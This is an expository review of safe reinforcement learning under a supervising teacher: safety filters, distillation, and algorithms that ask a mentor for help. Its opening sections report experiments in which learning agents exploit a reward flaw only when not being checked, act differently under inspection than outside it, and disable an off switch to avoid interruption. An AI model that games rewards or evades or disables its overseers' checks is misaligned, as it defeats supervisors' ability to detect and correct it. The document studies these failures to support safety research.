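Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning, both kinds of Sarsa and an evolution strategy. In their first task, the student chooses between doing a job for real or in simulation, and one choice in ten leads to the other option. The student can do the job as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. Doing the job for real earns two points more than doing it in simulation. Before the student acts for real, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated student exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real job, which costs the student 3 points.

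All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. From the rules of the task, we can work out what these policies earn on average:

| Algorithm | Final policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Chooses the real job, tries to exploit the flaw everywhere | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses the real job, exploits the flaw only there | 2.7 |
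| Intended behaviour, for comparison | Chooses the real job and does it properly | 1.8 |

Q-learning began with the intended behaviour but abandoned it for a policy that received far less reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that this may still be the best result for the supervisor, because the student's attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious. The evolution strategy received the most reward, but its behaviour during the check did not predict its behaviour outside it.

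The other two tasks were grid worlds from earlier work. In one, a supervisor might stop the student on its way to a goal unless the student first disabled the off switch. In the other, the student could pick up a small reward by drinking whisky, but random actions then replaced most of its choices. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. So a student that ignores changes to its actions does not resist supervision, but it also does not learn to avoid damaging itself.

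Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which training can favour avoiding a teacher. The student may come to prefer situations in which the teacher intervenes less, or its policy may change so that the teacher does not object to its current choice. Maximising total reward can lead to both, and Empirical Sarsa only to the first. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa favour neither. This avoidance can arise even if the student has no concept of a teacher, as long as policies with fewer overrides earn more reward. It occurred in practice when a student found a gap in HIRL's Blocker.

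These results cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, and methods that search over whole policies. Many modern students use policy gradients, which directly make successful actions more likely. Langlois and Everitt included a simple policy gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, in one further experiment. The student chose between three levers worth 1, 0 and −1 points, but the less likely its policy was to choose a lever, the more often that lever took effect. REINFORCE ended up averaging −0.54 points, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. REINFORCE behaves differently from the other algorithms, and Langlois and Everitt leave a precise description of its behaviour to future work.

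### Which action to store

A designer can change how a student responds by changing what the student stores. If Q-learning stores the proposed action with the result of the override, the override becomes part of the environment and the student adapts to it. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer could use this to make a student learn from the whisky while still ignoring the off switch. This works only if the override depends on the student's choice in the current state, not on its policy in other states.

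Robotics researchers often call the teacher a *safety filter*, a program that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one close to it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that algorithms that learn only from their current policy, such as PPO, have to store the action the student proposed. Algorithms that can also learn from other policies, such as Q-learning, can store either the proposed action or the safe one. Many deep learning students therefore have to store the proposed action, and the teacher becomes part of their environment. The student may come to depend on the filter and perform poorly without it, much as CISR's students stopped improving under soft resets.

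On the ledge, storing the proposal makes the stride and the step back look identical, because both return the student to the start and are worth $0.9 \times 6.56 = 5.90$ points. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action, so the student cannot tell a slightly unsafe one from a terrible one. They also examined students that treat the filter as part of their own policy and calculate how a change in the proposal changes the filtered action. Aliasing harmed these students more, because a small change in an unsafe proposal may not change the filtered action at all. With suitable remedies, though, this approach matched or outperformed storing the proposal in a range of environments.

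The usual remedy is to penalize the student for each override. As in SAILR, a small penalty is enough here, since 0.1 points lowers the value of the stride to 5.80, below the step back at 5.90. The program has to store the penalty with the action the student proposed. If it stores the penalty with the executed action instead, it lowers the value of the teacher's step back and leaves the value of the stride unchanged.

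Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got the best results with a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. If the longest safe stride is 40 centimetres, the penalty for proposing 60 is four times the penalty for proposing 50, so the student can learn which direction to improve in. A fixed penalty would be the same for both. They point out that even the squared penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy will always propose safe actions.

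### Keeping the filter

Dependence on the filter is not a problem if the filter stays in place after training. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a student can then learn the task without any penalty or other information about safety. They assume a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the student out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. With this filter, training is completely safe, and any algorithm that converges in ordinary tasks also converges here. The best policy with the filter gets as much reward as the best safe policy. In the route example, the best safe policy takes the long route, and it doesn't matter what the student would propose on the ledge.

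The guarantee holds only if the same filter stays in use after training. The filter must also never make a mistake or intervene unnecessarily, which is as demanding as CISR's conditions on resets. In Oh and colleagues' simulated navigation tasks, students with a filter committed no safety violations during training and performed at least as well as students without one.

Two later methods follow the same approach. *FAITH* (2026) adds no safety term to the task reward and lets the student adapt to the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes students that learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides by the filter. It presents using the same filter in training and deployment as critical.

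### Taking the filter away

A filter can be too slow or too dependent on good sensors to run on the finished robot. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines overrides with a safety reward in simulation and then removes the filter. The filter keeps a *control barrier function*, a number that is positive in safe states, from shrinking too fast as the robot nears a hazard. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs without the filter.

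Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, tested what different deep learning students do when the filter disappears. Three simulated robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles, each sensing only its surroundings. The filter prevented every collision in training. Gadipudi and colleagues then removed it and ran 300 episodes for each type of student. They also tested the same policies, without further training, in groups of 16 robots with two obstacles:

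| Student | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% |

SAC overvalued unsafe proposals because the filter had always corrected them before they led to a collision. Implicit Q-learning learns only from the actions that took effect, and never relies on the value of an action missing from its data. Implicit Q-learning therefore avoids the problem of the stride with an initial value of 10, and it reduced collisions by a factor of twelve. But the filter had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the student had no data on how to escape them, and with 16 robots they occurred in every episode.

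In *distillation*, the program generates states in which robots are about to collide, computes the filter's action in each, and trains the student to copy those actions. This doesn't require putting any robot in danger. Distillation made both kinds of student safe in the training scenario, so it contributed more to safety than the choice of learning algorithm. Students trained by distillation alone had the fewest collisions in the larger group, but only 92.6 percent of their robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6 percent when implicit Q-learning was added.

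Gadipudi and colleagues also tried the CBF-RL approach, which relies on a safety reward instead of distillation. With three robots and four obstacles, it led to collisions in 44 percent of episodes, and only 11.4 percent of the robots reached their goals. Yang, Werner and colleagues designed it for single robots, and it did far better with one robot. In a crowded arena, every route passes close to a hazard, so a reward for keeping away from hazards also discourages the student from reaching its goal.

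UOPD takes a related approach with language models. Its student learns to imitate the teacher's action wherever the teacher steps in, but only in situations that come up during training. Distillation at invented states requires a teacher that can choose an action for situations nobody has encountered. A filter with a formula for safe distances can do this for millions of states, which is far too many for a person watching a screen.

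## A student that asks the teacher for help

In most of the cases so far, something other than the student determined when it needed help, such as a designer's choice of trigger states or a program that estimated risks. Without such information, the student can still ask for help, but it has to recognize unfamiliar situations itself, as in PI-SRL. The teacher then shows what it would do in that situation. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, developed an algorithm of this kind for robots. It learns to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table, and asks a person for help only when necessary.

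In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) looked for conditions that guarantee a student can ask for help less and less often and still be almost as safe as its teacher, whom they call a mentor.

### Surviving every round

In each round $t$, the student sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks. If it asks, the teacher's action takes effect. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is therefore the product

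$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

A student with a risk of 0.001 per round has a nearly perfect average payoff of 0.999, but its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. Its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is less than one in 20,000. To survive 1,000 rounds with 99 percent probability, it would have to lower the risk to about 0.00001 per round.

Most learning theory adds payoffs up and requires only that the average shortfall go to zero. Suppose a student's risks add up to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. In a million rounds they add up to 1,000, which is an average of only 0.001, and the average keeps falling as $T$ grows. Yet the student has practically no chance of surviving. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total shortfall to go to zero. If $\pi^m$ is the teacher's policy, this shortfall, called the *regret*, is

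$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The student never sees the payoffs. A driver who gets home safely doesn't find out whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million. The student can learn about danger only from the teacher's answers, so it needs a way to apply an answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that for some constant $L$ and any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

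$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x' \rVert.$$

If the teacher said that braking was right in situation $x'$, then braking in situation $x$ is riskier than the teacher's own choice in $x$ by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. With $L = 0.01$ and a distance of 0.1, the extra risk is at most 0.001.

### Why asking rarely fails in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption, no algorithm works in general. If the share of rounds in which the student asks for help goes to zero, the student's worst-case regret goes to 1. In that worst case, the teacher survives with certainty and the student almost certainly doesn't.

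In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. They divide the range into equal sections and flip a coin to decide which action is safe in each. The safe action carries no risk, while the other action's risk rises with slope $L$ from zero at the section's edges to a peak in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the student learns nothing about one section from an answer in the section before it, and the gentle slope satisfies local generalization.

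Suppose there are 10,000 sections, $L$ is 1, and the student asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. The student gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections and has to guess in them. It guesses wrong about half the time, or in roughly 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025 and a maximum risk of 0.00005. These risks add up to about 11, so the student survives with a probability of about one in 77,000.

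The proof uses a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With 1,000 sections, the student could ask once in each and then always know the safe action. With a million, each section would be so narrow that a wrong action would hardly matter, and even a student that was wrong in every round would survive with a probability of about 78 percent. The proof holds even if the student knows $L$ and all the situations in advance.

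### Policies that a student can learn

The construction works only if the teacher's policy can switch between the two actions any number of times. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the student knows a class of policies that contains the teacher's, and that this class meets at least one of two conditions that limit its flexibility.

The first condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the situations one by one can force even the best learner to make. Some very simple classes fail this condition. Suppose the teacher brakes whenever the car ahead is closer than some fixed distance that the learner doesn't know. The opponent can keep picking a distance in the middle of the range still in doubt and force a mistake each time, without limit.

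The second condition is that the class has a finite *VC dimension* and the situations are *smooth*. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. For the braking rule it is 1, because no such rule brakes for a distant car but not for a near one. Situations are smooth if no region is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a region that makes up 1 percent of all situations comes up at most 10 percent of the time. This prevents an opponent from repeatedly choosing distances right next to the teacher's threshold.

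These are the conditions under which a student can learn from ordinary feedback when no mistake is fatal. This result means that a class that is learnable without catastrophes is also learnable with them, if the student can ask for help and the answers carry over to similar situations.

### Few mistakes, and only small ones

The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check for unfamiliar situations:

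1. The student keeps a finite list of policies that approximates the class, gives each a weight, and draws one at random in proportion to the weights. This policy proposes an action.
2. In a few randomly chosen rounds, the student asks the teacher and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. In every round, it searches the unfamiliar situations it has asked about for the nearest one where the teacher chose the proposed action. If even that one is too far away, it asks. Otherwise it carries out the action.

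In the third step, a nearby situation counts only if the teacher chose the action there that the student now wants to take. If the student wants to accelerate but the teacher braked in every similar situation, the student has to ask.

The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If the threshold is $r$, a mistake adds a risk of at most $Lr$. The student can therefore make more mistakes over a longer run and still have a lower total risk, as long as the threshold shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows. For situations described by one number, with $L = 1$ and without constants and logarithms, the bounds of Plaut and colleagues give:

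| Rounds | Distance threshold | Mistakes | Total extra risk | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 32% |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 3% |

In general, if $n$ numbers describe a situation, the regret shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows in proportion to $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.

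The rows of the table describe three different students, each of which chose its threshold for the length of its run. If its teacher is perfect, a single student's total risk never falls from one round to the next. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues write in their later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), that a standard trick removes the need to know $T$. The trick restarts the algorithm with ever longer planned runs. But restarting cannot undo the risk the student took in its first short run, so a student that doesn't know how long it will work cannot bring its total risk to zero this way.

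### From survival to reward

A student whose only objective is survival can learn to do nothing useful if its teacher also does nothing useful. The first paper also compares the student and teacher in the same situations, even when the student's own actions led to them. The 2025 paper covers full decision processes, in which actions change the state and the student is supposed to earn reward.

Plaut and colleagues start from a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A student on its own cannot tell which is which, and trying one may be irreversible. Many theories avoid the problem by resetting the student or assuming that every state remains reachable. Others judge the student only by how well it does from its current state, so a student in Hell counts as a success because no action there is better than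 any other. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the student's run with a separate run by the teacher from the same start. If the teacher goes to Heaven and the student to Hell, the student's regret is nearly $T$.

Their proof builds up to this case in three steps, called reductions:

1. Take any algorithm that learns from the teacher's answer in every round. If it gets an answer in only $k$ randomly chosen rounds out of $T$, the bound on its mistakes is the bound for $k$ rounds multiplied by $T/k$. Five mistakes in 1,000 rounds with answers become at most 5,000 in a million.
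2. Adding the distance check turns this algorithm into one that avoids catastrophe.
3. Any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly as much reward as the teacher, without further changes.

For the third step, let $s_t^m$ be the teacher's states in its own run and $s_t$ and $a_t$ the student's states and actions. Plaut and colleagues split the student's loss of reward into two parts:

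$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m)) - \sum_t r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\Big]}_{\text{loss from worse states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)) - \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{loss from worse actions}}.$$

The second part is small because the student rarely departs from the teacher's action. The first part is harder because one wrong action can lead to worse states for the rest of the run. The student never observes payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the safety bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use payoffs that represent the chances of moving to particular states, so that the bound limits how far the student's states can drift from the teacher's. If the total drift is at most 0.01, the student loses at most about 1 percent of the possible reward, even if every departure leads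 to Hell.

Regret and the number of questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so their averages per step go to zero. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states that doesn't require resets or assume every error is reversible. In 2019, Vanessa Kosoy and, separately, Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues also studied students that can ask for help, but their results cover only finitely many states, and their bounds grow with the number of states. Kosoy's student can do better than its teacher if the teacher takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, while Plaut and colleagues guarantee performance only up to the teacher's level.

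### What the teacher has to provide

Both guarantees compare the student with the teacher. If the teacher has a risk of 0.001 per round, the teacher and a student that matches it perfectly each have a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. As the number of rounds grows, the teacher's chance of survival approaches zero, and so does the regret in the first paper, whatever the student does. The 2025 paper instead compares the logarithms of the two products, which still reveals a student that is much less safe than an unsafe teacher. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a teacher who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such teacher exists.

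The teacher only has to know one safe action in the current state. It doesn't have to recognise every dangerous action, as the person in HIRL does, or watch the student all the time. But it has to follow a fixed policy, giving the same answer each time a state comes up. Two doctors on different shifts, or one doctor on a good and a bad day, could give answers that don't fit any single policy in the class the student considers.

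The answer also has to arrive before the state changes, because in the model the question, answer and action all take place within one step. A surgical robot can often hold still while it waits, but a car moving at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres if the person needs two seconds to look up and decide. The car would have to ask earlier or have a backup policy that keeps it safe while it waits, and the theorems include neither.

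The number of questions the student asks is another obstacle. Under the 2025 bound, halving the share of steps in which the student asks requires a run $2^{2n+2}$ times as long, which is 16 times for a state described by one number and about four million times for a state described by ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds barely improve with time when $n$ is large, and suggest giving the student recorded examples to start with.

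The bounds can also be very large under the smoothness assumption, because they contain a term with $1/\sigma$. If each of three coordinates varies by only a thousandth of its range from one step to the next, $\sigma$ is about one in a billion. The list of policies can be enormous too. For a VC dimension of 5 and an accuracy of 1 percent, the first paper's bound on its size is about $10^{18}$. Plaut and colleagues do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

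### Knowing what is unfamiliar

The student doesn't need to know $L$ or how states are encoded as numbers, but it must measure exactly how far it is from the nearest state where it has already asked for help. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem.

They give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so an answer about one applies to the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a suitable measure of similarity would have to place the two spots far apart, and whoever built it would have to know about the jump. The designer no longer has to mark trigger states, but may have to put part of the same knowledge into the measure.

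Trinh, Nguyen, Plaut and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested how well a trained student recognises unfamiliar situations. In the video game CoinRun, the student had learned to collect a coin that was always at the far right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the student tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. The student could ask a second program, trained on the test levels, what to do next.

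Trinh and colleagues tried seven rules for when the student should ask for help. Five were based on how uncertain the student was about its action, and two on how unusual the scene looked to an anomaly detector. With every rule, the student collected the coin more often than a student without help. But with the uncertainty rules, the student mostly asked when it had reached the wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than the uncertainty rules and about as well as the anomaly detector.

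To see how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues also trained two rules directly on the test levels, which would not be possible in practice. Both did far better than all the others. With the rule that used the screen image, the student asked for help in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. With the rule that used the student's own internal features, it asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1 percent) than when it was not (13.4 percent), because the rule had learned to request help near ledges instead. The student's features apparently did not represent the coin, because the student could succeed during training by just running right. A distance check based on such features would treat a misplaced coin as familiar.

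In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 19 environments. Their student also had to decide when to take control back, and it interacted with the expert only after training. They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies for switching control. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best possible policies. These experiments measured performance after training, on tasks where failure was harmless, so they test the ability to recognise unfamiliar situations but not the safety guarantee.

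### Asking without a measure of distance

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces distance with a pessimistic expectation. The student receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards can be as low as $-L$ (this $L$ is unrelated to the one above). It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to those with short programs. With experience, it grows confident that familiar behaviour will keep earning good rewards. When something new happens, it cannot rule out receiving $-L$ for ever after. If its predicted value falls to $-1$ or below, the teacher takes over.

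If the student assigns this disaster probability $p$, the value it predicts is at most $1-(L+1)p$. With $L = 1{,}000$, a probability of 0.2 percent is enough to make the student hand over control.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the student will never be the first to cause an event $E$ if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and $C$ is a constant. Nobody has to tell the student what the event is. However, each extra bit in its description doubles the $L$ required, so protection against an event that takes 20 bits more to describe requires an $L$ about a million times as large. A larger $L$ also makes the student more cautious about harmless novelties. It cannot tell good new events from bad ones, so it may never reach a level of performance that its teachers have not shown it.

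The student also hands over control at random to learn from its teachers. It does so at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the teacher then stays in control for a number of steps that grows slowly with $t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the published schedule would leave the teacher in control about 70 percent of the time after a million steps and about 4 percent after a trillion. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the student eventually does about as well as its best teacher at almost all times, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the state. But this result compares the two starting from the student's current state, so it would hold even for a student already in Hell. Only the result about new events protects the student from getting there, and it requires that no teacher ever causes the event.

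No computer can run the algorithm exactly, because it would have to consider every possible program. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, but they have not yet tested this.
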